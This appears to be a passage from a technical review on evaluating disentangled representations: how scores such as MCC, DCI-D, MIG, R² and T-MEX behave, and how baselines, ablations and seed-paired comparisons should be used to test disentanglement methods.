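The mixed encoder scores 0.894 on MCC and 0.08 on DCI-D. Both numbers are correct. They differ because MCC falls slowly when a little of a second factor leaks into a code, while DCI-D falls fast. For the codes z1 + 0.1z2 and 0.1z1 + z2, MCC is 0.995, which alone would make the encoder look nearly perfect, and DCI-D is 0.56, which alone would make it look mediocre.

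DCI-D is the same for the mixed encoder and the spiral because it depends only on the codes' relative weights, and in both cases one code's weight is about twice the other's. The weights themselves are large for the mixed encoder and close to zero for the spiral, but only the informativeness score reflects this difference. Reports of DCI-D should therefore always include informativeness.

Eastwood and Williams point out that the rotation problem of factor analysis also affects these scores. If the model's rotation is arbitrary, disentanglement and completeness depend on that rotation, but informativeness remains valid.

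### Earlier evidence that scores disagree

In a 2022 review, Carbonneau and colleagues noted that most disentanglement scores correlate with each other on simple datasets but not on more complex, realistic ones. Even scores that correlate may rank different models as the best.

A score can also change with the probe. Eastwood and Williams compared four models on pictures of a teapot with five known factors. PCA had a DCI-D of 0.29 with the lasso, a linear probe with a penalty that sets small weights to zero, and 0.50 with a random forest. With the lasso, an ordinary VAE scored about the same as a variant designed for disentanglement (0.67 and 0.66), but with the forest it scored slightly lower (0.86 and 0.90).

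*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) presents cases in which a score is plainly wrong, including one for the FactorVAE score. To compute this score, a researcher holds one factor fixed, finds the code that varies least, and checks how reliably that code identifies the fixed factor. In the paper's example, three codes each mix all three factors in similar proportions, yet the score is 1 because a different code varies least for each fixed factor. The mixed encoder above would also score 1.

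They also show that DCI-D can be too low. If there are 11 factors, and each code has 80 per cent of its importance for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the others, DCI-D is only 0.6, because the ten small shares together add a lot to the entropy.

Their example of a DCI-D score that is too high is less convincing. One code has importance 1 for the first factor, and the other has 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second, which gives a DCI-D of 0.957. But 90 per cent of the second code's importance is for the second factor. The real defect is that the codes barely capture the second factor, and the informativeness score would show that.

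MIG passed both tests, but only for the property that each factor has one code. The example with 10z1 + z2 has this property.

### Four properties a score should have

Joshi and colleagues, who presented their study at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, tested the scores more systematically. They used encoders defined by formulas, by default with five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged over five random seeds. They varied the correlation between factors, the number of codes and the number of samples, and judged each score by four properties:

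1. It does not depend on how strongly the factors correlate with each other, only on the encoder.
2. It equals 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that varies independently, and is lower if one is missing. An encoder may drop a factor that the others determine.
3. It does not change when an encoder has more codes than factors but recovers the factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for an encoder that outputs random numbers.

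None of the scores has all four:

| Score | 1. Correlated factors | 2. Missing factors | 3. Extra codes | 4. Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI-D | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

R² does best in this comparison, but it also tests for less, because it accepts any invertible linear mixture.

### Errors from correlated factors

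Suppose both factors have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The correlation between z1 and the first code of the mixed encoder, 2z1 + z2, is

(2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

By symmetry, the second pair has the same correlation, so this is also the MCC. It is 2/√5 = 0.894 at ρ = 0 and 2.9/√8.6 = 0.989 at ρ = 0.9. The score rises even though the encoder has not changed, because z2 is now correlated with z1, so adding z2 to a code lowers the code's correlation with z1 by less.

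Joshi and colleagues conclude that correlated factors make an entangled encoder look better than it is, and they state that MCC tends to 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. This holds for the symmetric mixtures in their derivation, where each code contains more of one factor than of the other. It does not hold for every linear mixture. For the rotated encoder,

MCC = ½ · [√((1 + ρ)/2) + √((1 − ρ)/2)]

which falls from 0.707 at ρ = 0 to 0.599 at ρ = 0.9, and tends to 0.5. One of its codes is the difference between the factors. When the factors are nearly equal, this difference has little to do with either of them. The direction of the error therefore depends on the mixing, and a researcher who does not know the mixing cannot correct for it.

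Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also overstate the problem in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* when they write that MCC would reach 1 for linear mixtures of causally related factors. By the formula above, MCC reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation. At realistic correlations it stays below 1, but a score of 0.989 is still close enough to mislead.

MIG has the opposite fault, because it can penalise a perfect encoder. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, its score for perfectly separated codes fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.99. The code for z2 also carries information about z1 because the factors are correlated. For Gaussian factors this information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 1.96 nats at ρ = 0.99. That is about 70 per cent of a factor's entropy when its values are divided into 20 bins, so even a perfect encoder can score only about 0.3.

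DCI-D with a linear probe does better here. The probe uses all the codes at once, so its weights describe how to undo the mixing at any correlation. The mixed encoder scores 0.08 and the rotated encoder 0 at every ρ below 1. Decision-tree probes are less stable, since a tree can split on either of two correlated codes. Joshi and colleagues also object that DCI-D is close to 0 for almost any real mixture, so it cannot distinguish a linearly entangled encoder from a useless one.

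R² stays at 1 for both the mixed and the rotated encoder, which is why Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But correlation inflates R² when the encoder omits a factor. At ρ = 0.9, the lossy encoder's only code predicts z2 with an R² of 0.81, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.905. This prediction depends on the correlation in the dataset and would fail if z2 varied independently.

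If a simulator is available, the best remedy is to score the encoder on inputs whose factors vary independently, as *CITRIS* does. But some of those inputs will be unlike anything in the training data, so a low score may mean that the encoder generalises badly rather than that it mixes the factors on familiar inputs.

### Missing factors and extra codes

Joshi and colleagues dropped factors one at a time from an encoder that was otherwise perfect. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one code was left. R² fell in proportion to the share of independent factors that remained.

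Their paper gives two incompatible accounts of DCI-D. The main text reports that the score falls steadily as the encoder drops independent factors. An appendix proves that the score tends to 1 no matter how many factors are missing, and uses this to explain the same experiment.

A lossy encoder with a single code for two factors can get a DCI-D score of 1 or 0, depending on how the probe measures importance. The lasso sets all weights for the missing factor to zero, so that factor drops out of the formula and the encoder scores 1. In a random forest, the importances for each factor add up to 1 as long as the trees make any splits, even if they have only fitted noise. The single code then has an importance of 1 for both factors, so the encoder scores 0.

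By the same arithmetic, DCI-D falls steadily as the encoder drops more factors. If the encoder keeps nine of ten factors and the forest spreads the importance for the missing one evenly over the nine codes, DCI-D is 0.86. If the encoder keeps five, it is 0.35. The paper refers to the lasso in one derivation and to tree-based probes in others, which may well explain the contradiction. A DCI-D value means little unless the paper that reports it names the probe.

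Extra codes affect different scores differently. When Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor as a sine and a cosine, MCC was about 0.85, even though the two codes together determine the factor. When they spread each factor over ten codes, MCC fell to about 0.65. DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 because no code encoded more than one factor.

DCI-D was the misleading score for linear mixtures. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though every code still mixed the factors. This is probably because a few of the 50 random mixtures of five factors happen to lie close to each factor, and the probe relies on those. Modern networks often have hundreds of codes for a handful of factors, so a high DCI-D is weak evidence that their codes are disentangled.

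### Scores for pure noise

Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder that outputs random numbers, using as many codes as factors and half as many codes as samples. Its MCC was 0.83, although such an encoder should score 0.

Part of the explanation is chance. Over n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically about 1/√n in size, not exactly 0. MCC ignores the sign and picks the best match among m codes. The largest of m such chance correlations is roughly √(2 ln m / n), which Joshi and colleagues use as a lower bound on the score of a random encoder:

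| m/n | Bound | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

The bound values are for m = 10. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to the approximation being rough with few codes and few samples, but this does not seem to explain all of it. For ten codes and 20 samples of Gaussian noise, the largest chance correlation for a factor averages about 0.43, and the average MCC cannot exceed this. Even two codes and four samples, which have the same ratio, give at most 0.67, so something else in the experiment must have contributed to the 0.83. The mechanism is real, but the reported scores are probably higher than most researchers would get from noise.

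Joshi and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this experiment, that MCC is unreliable if m/n is above about 0.1. Their own formula does not support a rule based on the ratio alone:

| Codes m | Samples n | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

The noise level depends mostly on the number of samples, because the number of codes, m, enters only through its logarithm. The first two rows have the same ratio but very different noise levels, while the last two have nearly the same noise level although their ratios differ by a factor of 100. An evaluation with 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples would fail the rule even though noise adds very little to its score. One with ten codes and 100 samples would barely pass, although noise alone can produce a score of about 0.2.

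Measuring the noise level directly is safer. A researcher can replace the latent vectors with random ones of the same size, or shuffle them among the inputs, and report the resulting MCC beside the real one. The researcher can also choose the pairs and the signs of their correlations on half of the data, then compute the signed correlations on the other half, where correlations due to noise average 0.

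R² on held-out data is close to 0 or negative for noise, so it needs no such correction. DCI-D, however, can be high by chance. If the lasso happens to leave only one nonzero weight, the code with that weight appears to predict exactly one factor, and DCI-D is 1. The probe's R² would be about 0, which is another reason to report the two together.

MIG needs many samples because it estimates a table of probabilities. With 20 bins each for the factor and the code, the table has 400 cells. At 1,000 samples, two unrelated variables appear to share about 0.18 nats of information, or 6 per cent of the entropy. At 10,000 samples, this falls to 0.018 nats. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, MIG gave no value with 50 samples, while MCC settled by about 100 samples in most settings and DCI-D by about 500.

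### Choosing a score

Joshi and colleagues turn their results into a checklist:

- Before scoring, compare the number of codes with the number of samples, and compute every score for a random encoder of the same size.
- Find out whether the factors are correlated, and whether there are more or fewer codes than factors.
- If the factors are independent and m = d, MCC, DCI-D and R² are all reliable.
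- If the factors are correlated, prefer R².
- If there are more codes than factors, use several scores and compare the result with an encoder that has as many codes as factors.
- Do not treat a high MCC as proof of recovery if the factors are correlated or the samples few, or a high DCI-D as proof of disentanglement if there are many extra codes.

The third item needs a qualification because, even under these ideal conditions, the rotated encoder gets 0.707, 0 and 1 on the three scores. Each score is reliable only as a test of the kind of match it measures, so a researcher has to decide first whether a linear mixture would be good enough.

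The advice to prefer R² has a similar limit, because R² can't show whether correlated factors have separate codes. A researcher who needs to check this can use test inputs with independent factors, report DCI-D with a linear probe alongside the probe's R², or use a score designed for dependent factors.

### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues propose such a score, the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. The researcher writes down which factors each code should depend on. For every code and factor, a statistical test checks whether the code still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of test results that differ from what the researcher expected, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

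Holding the other factors fixed removes the problem with correlation. If a code equals z1, it may correlate with z2 across the dataset, but it does not vary among inputs with the same z1. So T-MEX is 0 for the rescaled and bent encoders, apart from errors in the tests. It is 2 for the rotated encoder and the spiral, because each code depends on one extra factor.

A perfect encoder can score above 0 because the tests sometimes detect a dependence that isn't there. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of this is up to 5 per cent for each absent dependence. With two absent dependences, the expected score is therefore up to 0.1, if the tests never miss a real dependence.

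Yao and colleagues tested the score on a code that should depend only on the first of three related hidden variables. They used 50 simulated datasets with 4,096 observations each:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for z1 | R² for z2 | R² for z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

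Yao and colleagues made the deliberately mixed model by adding z2 and z3 to the code of the well-trained one. Its R² for z1 is still 0.94, and its R² for the other two variables is lower than before, so R² does not reveal the leak. T-MEX detects both errors in every dataset. When Yao and colleagues used the codes to correct for z1 while estimating the effect of one observed variable on another, the size of the error in that estimate tracked T-MEX rather than R².

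They also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models that detect grooming in videos of ants from an experiment on the effect of a pathogen. Among models with an accuracy above 80 per cent, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1.

Each T-MEX test gives a yes-or-no result, so with enough data a leak of 1 per cent counts as much as complete mixing. With little data, the tests may miss a large leak. A missing factor can also leave the score unchanged, because the lossy encoder's only code depends on z1 alone, as it should. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX only partly meets their requirements for correlated factors and random codes, and fails the other two.

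### Orthogonality scores

Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* that a rotated latent space is just as useful for common tasks as one whose codes line up with the factors, as long as different factors occupy perpendicular directions.

Their method looks for the directions that matter for each factor. It starts with the full latent space and repeatedly removes the direction that contributes least to predicting the factor, with a neural network making the prediction at each step. The rise in error after each removal gives the importance of the lost direction. The overlap between the subspaces of two factors is then

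O = (1/min(Rj, Rk)) · Σl Σs (bl · cs)²

where the bl are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, the cs span the second, and Rj and Rk are the numbers of dimensions. O is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The full score, importance-weighted orthogonality, also takes the importance of each direction into account. A companion score, importance-weighted rank, measures how few directions each factor needs.

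For the rotated encoder, the directions for the two factors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their dot product is 0, so the overlap is 0, the best possible value. DCI-D gives the same encoder its worst possible score. For the mixed encoder, the directions are (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5, so the overlap is (−4/5)² = 0.64. On the spiral, predicting either factor takes both dimensions, so the overlap is 1.

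Low overlap is therefore the natural test for a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a rotation, such as the LeJEPA theorem of Klindt and colleagues. Linear R² is too lenient, because the mixed encoder also scores 1, while MCC and DCI-D are too strict.

Across six datasets and six types of model, Geyer and colleagues found that their scores correlated with performance on three common tasks more strongly than MIG or DCI did. This supports their argument when another network reads the whole latent vector and can undo a rotation by itself. The result does not apply to tools that act on single codes, such as the household robot's controller.

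## Comparison with models that had no disentanglement objective

Many researchers add a term to the training loss that is meant to separate the factors. If the resulting encoder matches the factors well, the cause may be the added term, the network's design, the data or the rest of the training. The match is evidence that the term helped only if the same model, trained without it, matches the factors less well.

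The comparison needs a score that the disentanglement term could change. Suppose that training without the term produces the rotated encoder and training with it produces the rescaled one. Linear R² is 1 for both, so the term would appear to have no effect if this were the only score. But MCC rises from 0.707 to 1, and DCI-D rises from 0 to 1.

### Baselines and what each rules out

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out if it scores much lower |
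|---|---|
| Same network without the extra loss term | The architecture, the data and the rest of the loss produce the match |
| Plain autoencoder, which only compresses and reconstructs | Compression alone produces the match |
| PCA on the raw input, with as many components as the model has codes | The factors are already the main linear directions in the data |
| Same network with random weights | The factors are readable without any training |
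| Trained network, with the labels shuffled among the inputs | The probe or the score finds matches where none exist |
| Same network trained to output the true factors | None, but it shows how high a score to expect |

Removing the extra term, which researchers call an ablation, is the most direct test. It isn't always obvious what to remove, though. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean μj and a noise variance σj² for each code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the mean plus random noise. The loss is

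reconstruction error + β · ½ Σj (μj² + σj² − ln σj² − 1)

The β-VAE, a popular method for disentanglement, sets the weight β on the KL term above the ordinary VAE's value of 1. The version without its disentanglement objective is therefore the ordinary VAE. Comparing a β-VAE only with a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, does not separate the effect of the larger β from what the ordinary VAE already achieves.

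Comparison with an untrained network is most important when the probe is flexible. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps, for example, reached perfect accuracy on language models with random weights. When scores are low, a supervised network helps show whether the factor can be recovered at all. If the images show a square, which looks the same after a quarter-turn, even a network trained on the true angles can't recover them, so a low score for the angle isn't evidence against the unsupervised model.

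### What to hold equal

For a fair comparison, the models must differ only in their objective. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) used the same network, optimiser, batch size and ten codes for every method. It also fixed six strengths in advance for each term added to the objective, and trained each setting with 50 seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its initial weights.

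Unequal tuning can make one model appear better than an identical one. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 50 runs is on average 0.22 above the mean. A new method reported at its best run would then appear to beat an identical baseline reported at its average by that amount.

Most disentanglement scores need the true factors, so anyone who chooses a setting by its score has used those factors as labels, even if the training did not. The baseline's settings should then be chosen by the same score. Locatello and colleagues also object to showing only that some setting and seed score well, because this does not tell a user without labels how to find that run.

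### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues began with a proof that some assumption is unavoidable. If there are at least two factors, and they are independent and continuous, then infinitely many bijections f leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor. The proof builds such a function by rotating a Gaussian:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
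2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round Gaussian cloud.
3. Rotate or reflect the cloud with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The cloud looks the same as before, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

If two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the values (0.5, 0.9), step 2 gives (0, 1.28). The rotated encoder's matrix turns this into (0.91, −0.91), and the last step gives (0.82, 0.18). Lowering only the second factor to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), so both outputs change.

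Suppose a program draws images from the factors z. A different program could start from z′ = f(z), where f is an invertible function that mixes the factors, then undo f and draw the same images equally often. A model trained only on the images has no information about which program made them, and its codes can't separate both z and z′.

The theorem adds to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result an explicit construction in which every latent variable depends on every factor. Unsupervised methods may still succeed in practice, because real data may have structure that suits a particular method. But when an unsupervised model separates the factors, something other than the distribution of the images must have favoured that solution.

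### Twelve thousand models

To find out how much the disentanglement objective contributes, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on seven datasets, using six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each, for a total of 12,600 models. Their journal version adds an eighth dataset and reports over 14,000 models.

They then predicted each model's disentanglement score from its settings. The choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance on average. The objective and its strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a good seed and a poorly chosen strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a well-chosen strength.

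These percentages compare the added terms with one another rather than with no added term, since the ordinary VAE is only one of the 36 settings. They also depend on the range of strengths tested, and a wider range would have made strength look more important. The study is therefore strong evidence that one can learn little about a method from a single run, but weaker evidence that the added terms do nothing.

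Choosing a good run without labels was also difficult, because neither the reconstruction error nor any other label-free quantity reliably predicted the scores. Choosing the objective and strength by their score on labelled data gave a setting that did at least as well as a random model in 80.7 per cent of trials when the score and dataset stayed the same. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score also changed.

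It is also worth checking what an added term changed. Most of the terms push the noisy codes that the decoder receives during training to be uncorrelated, and they generally succeeded. But researchers use the means as the latent vector, and stronger terms often made the means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose added term acts on the means directly.

### Why ordinary VAEs line up with the factors

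Rotating a VAE's latent space doesn't change its reconstruction target or ideal loss if the decoder reverses the rotation. Ordinary VAEs still line up with the factors more often than expected by chance. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a shortcut in the standard implementation, which adds independent noise to each latent dimension. Most programmers probably chose this because it is easy to compute.

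Halving the noise variance of any informative code adds about the same penalty to the loss. The model therefore has, in effect, a fixed amount of precision to distribute, and it lowers the loss by giving more to the codes where noise would add the most reconstruction error. In an example by Rolínek and colleagues, noise with variance s1 on the first code and s2 on the second adds 50s1 + 3s2 to the reconstruction error. If the product s1s2 is fixed at p², the lowest possible added error is 2√(50 × 3) p, or 24.5p. After a 45-degree rotation, both codes affect the output strongly. The added error is then 30.5s1 + 22.5s2, and its minimum is 52.4p.

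The rotation more than doubles the error, so training moves away from it. Turning the original codes by about 5 degrees, however, lowers the minimum error to 23.2p, because their effects on the output are not exactly perpendicular. VAE training therefore tends towards the directions that PCA would find in the output near each data point. These match the factors only if different factors change the image in perpendicular ways and by different amounts. If two factors had perpendicular effects of equal size, every rotation would give the same error.

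Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes, with a variant of MIG as the score:

| Model | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE whose noise can be correlated | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The ordinary VAE already shows half of the β-VAE's advantage over the autoencoder. Allowing correlated noise, which removes the reason to prefer any rotation, eliminates almost all of that advantage, even though the network still has the larger β. The difference of 0.12 between the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE is hard to measure, since its standard error would be 0.057 with ten seeds each and 0.10 with three. The researchers also chose β by the disentanglement score, so the β-VAE benefited somewhat from labels.

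### Removing the advantage from the data

If VAEs succeed because the data suit them, a small change to the data should make them fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, made such a change in three steps:

1. They trained β-VAEs with many seeds and kept the run with the highest MIG and the run with the lowest.
2. They froze both encoders and trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern had to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones.
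3. They trained all the models from scratch on the altered images.

The factors themselves stayed the same, and a person can still recognise them in the altered pictures. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. These are the average MIG scores over ten seeds on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six factors:

| Model | Original | Altered | Random noise |
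|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.06 | – | – |

The β-VAE scores little better on the altered images than a plain autoencoder does on the originals. PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in time, is unaffected, so the factors must still be recoverable from the altered images. Retuning the VAEs did not restore their scores. Much stronger penalties helped somewhat, but only after the models had begun to switch off necessary codes.

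The results on dSprites are less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on images altered with the designed pattern, but random noise also lowered it, to 0.14. For FactorVAE, noise lowered the score more than the pattern did (to 0.16, compared with 0.20). Zietlow and colleagues explain that some factors, such as orientation, change these images so little that noise hides them.

Because the pattern was designed to cause failure, the experiment does not show how often natural data would do the same, and the paper leaves this question open. It does show that a high score on a standard benchmark can depend on the benchmark itself. A researcher who compares only with an ablated VAE might therefore underestimate the effect of the added term, because the data helps the ablated model in the same way.

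### Disentangled codes from an image generator

In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021), Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues started from StyleGAN 2, a network trained to turn random vectors into realistic images, with no disentanglement term in its loss. They looked for ten perpendicular directions in its latent space, then trained an encoder to estimate an image's position along each one.

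On Isaac3D, a dataset with nine factors, the best method of choosing directions reached a MIG of 0.448. InfoStyleGAN, a related generator with an added disentanglement term, had scored 0.328 at one size and 0.404 at another. On 3D Shapes, also called Shapes3D, the best result was 0.398.

Scores varied widely with the method used to choose directions. The four methods scored 0.448, 0.352, 0.190 and 0.140 on Isaac3D, and none was best on all four datasets. Choosing the best method for each dataset requires labels. The Isaac3D scores come from a single generator, so the best method's standard deviation of 0.005 does not include variation between generators. Khrulkov and colleagues had to read most of the scores for the comparison with VAEs off published plots.

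The experiment is good evidence that a model can reach scores of this size without a disentanglement loss, but it isn't evidence that no assumptions were involved. Three of the four methods rank directions by how much they vary or how strongly they change the network's output. Rolínek and colleagues found much the same preference in VAEs.

### Time, weak labels and interventions

The impossibility theorem applies to learners that see separate, unlabelled inputs. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommended using data that contain more information, and much of the later research did so.

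Comparing video frames can help because factors often change one at a time. Suppose z1 increases by 1 between two frames and z2 stays the same. In a perfect copy of the factors, one code changes by 1, while in the rotated encoder both codes change by 0.71. A loss that adds up the absolute changes is 1 for the copy and 1.41 for the rotated encoder, so it can distinguish the two encoders, which is impossible from single frames. SlowVAE uses a loss that similarly favors changes in few codes.

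Weak labels give partial information about the factors, for example that a group of images shares one factor. Other methods use a small number of exact labels or, like *CITRIS*, a record of interventions.

The extra information needs its own ablation. For a method that uses time, a researcher can pair each frame with a random one instead of its neighbour. For a method that uses labels, the baseline should get the same labels, perhaps to fit a linear map to an ordinary VAE's codes. Such a check is necessary even for SlowVAE, which has an identifiability proof based on changes over time. Its MIG fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on the altered images, and Zietlow and colleagues conclude that it relied more on the structure of the images than on time.

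### An untrained transformer with a high R²

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows how well an untrained network can score. The study trained small transformers only to predict the next token in sequences from artificial agents that respond to each other. Shai and colleagues had used processes without such feedback.

The main experiment has two agents, each with two or three hidden states. At every step, each agent receives a symbol from the other, emits one of its own, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the symbol it received. Each token records both symbols, and a sequence has eight tokens. The ground-truth factors are beliefs, meaning the best possible estimates of each agent's hidden state given the tokens so far.

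Ehrlich and colleagues prove that beliefs about the two agents stay independent if they start independent, even though the agents keep influencing each other. A network can therefore store the two beliefs separately. In the main experiment this takes 5 dimensions, while a table of all joint combinations would take 11.

After training, a linear probe on the last layer recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, and at least 0.998 in a second setup where the agents swapped roles. But in the second setup, the probe had already reached at least 0.83 for both agents before training.

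An R² of 0.83 would look respectable in many papers, but here an untrained network reaches it, probably because the latest token carries much of the information about the hidden states and random layers don't erase it. A linear probe on the token embeddings alone can compute any function of the current token and its position.

Training still greatly reduced the unexplained share of the variance, from as much as 0.17 to 0.002 or less, a factor of about 85 between the two limits. This drop is easier to see in 1 − R² than in R². In further controls, probes fitted to beliefs from shuffled sequences failed throughout training, and probes fitted to the beliefs from two positions earlier had clearly larger errors than those fitted to the current beliefs.

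Ehrlich and colleagues also counted dimensions for up to five agents that pass messages in a circle. For five agents, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions (8 per agent), while the joint table needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048. With three or more agents, the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents. The result for five agents is weaker evidence of a bias towards separate beliefs than the results for three and four, because the network had only 120 dimensions, fewer than the 124 that joint beliefs would have needed.

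When one agent's symbols are hidden, the beliefs no longer separate, and the ideal predictor needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In a test with five versions of the agents, networks given both agents' symbols needed 16 components on average to explain 95 per cent of the variance, while those given only one agent's needed 27 or 28. The count rose in all ten comparisons, but there was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80 per cent. All the networks had the same architecture, so the separation depends on their input.

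### Swapping one agent's belief

A probe shows that a belief is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by overwriting the belief about one agent:

1. Fit a linear map from the beliefs to the last layer's activations, h ≈ c + E1b1 + E2b2, where b1 and b2 are the beliefs about the two agents.
2. Take the belief b1′ about the first agent from another sequence, at the same position.
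3. Add E1(b1′ − b1) to the activations at the last position.
4. Let the network finish its prediction, and compare it with the exact prediction for b1′ and b2.

The researchers measured the distance between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If the distance to the counterfactual prediction is 0.50 without the edit and 0.01 with it, the edit has closed 98 per cent of the gap. In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98 per cent. When the researchers moved the belief only part of the way, the edits closed between 81 and 99 per cent of the gap at every step.

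The method did not work for every process. With a third kind of agent, paired with one from the main experiment, the edits closed 74 and 90 per cent of the gap in one arrangement. With the roles swapped, they closed 69 per cent for one agent and −41 per cent for the other, so the second edit moved the prediction further from its target. Removing the part of that edit that overlapped with the other agent's belief raised the −41 per cent to only 14 per cent. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these cases fail.

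Even a perfect fit cannot show that the network uses a factor, so testing this requires an intervention. The edits succeeded only when the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to activations. Reversing the probes, which map activations to beliefs, did not work well, apparently because probes sometimes read faint directions that track the belief but have little effect on the output. For example, suppose one activation is z1 plus noise and another is exactly 0.1z1, but the rest of the network ignores the second. The best probe reads only the second, with an R² of 1, yet changing that activation has no effect on the prediction.

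The edit shows only how the network reads out its beliefs, not how it computes them, because it comes after the last layer, where only a normalisation and the output step remain. Sutter and colleagues' objection to flexible alignment maps applies less here, because the linear map is fitted to the beliefs and not to the outcome of the swap.

### Reading a results table

The made-up results below show how the baselines work together. A researcher trains networks with five codes on images with five independent factors. Each row uses the same five seeds, which fix the initial weights and the data order.

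| Model | MCC for seeds 1 to 5 | Mean MCC | Mean linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the objective | 0.94, 0.81, 0.90, 0.76, 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Objective removed | 0.83, 0.72, 0.88, 0.69, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Untrained | 0.55, 0.60, 0.52, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.04 for every seed | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Supervised | 0.97, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With shuffled labels, the probe scores close to 0, so neither the probe nor the number of samples is inflating the results. R² rises from 0.84 to 0.97 with training, but it rises by the same amount without the disentanglement objective. Reporting only the 0.97 would therefore wrongly suggest that the objective caused the improvement.

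MCC gives a different result because it is sensitive to rotation. The untrained networks score 0.56, about what heavy mixing gives. For example, an orthogonal matrix with 0.6 on the diagonal and −0.4 everywhere else mixes all five factors and scores 0.60. Training without the objective adds 0.22, and the objective adds another 0.08, leaving a gap of 0.11 to the supervised ceiling. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary training. The experiment would be worth repeating on altered images to see whether the data happen to suit the network.

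The strength of the evidence for the 0.08 difference depends on whether the researcher pairs the runs by seed. Both models were trained with the same seeds, and the model with the disentanglement objective does better in every pair, by 0.11, 0.09, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired difference is 0.03 to 0.13. Treating the runs as unrelated samples widens the interval to −0.03 to 0.19, which includes zero. Without matching seeds, the researcher would need about 15 runs per model to detect a difference of this size reliably.

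Selective reporting could easily double the apparent effect. Comparing the best run with the objective (0.94) to the average without it (0.78) gives a difference of 0.16, but the best run without it scores 0.88. Tuning could also explain part of the difference. If the researcher tried six strengths of the objective and kept the one with the highest average MCC, chance alone could raise that average by up to about 0.04, even if all six were equally good. Rerunning the chosen strength and the ablated model with new seeds would remove that advantage.

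## Which factors count as the ground truth, and tests on real measurements

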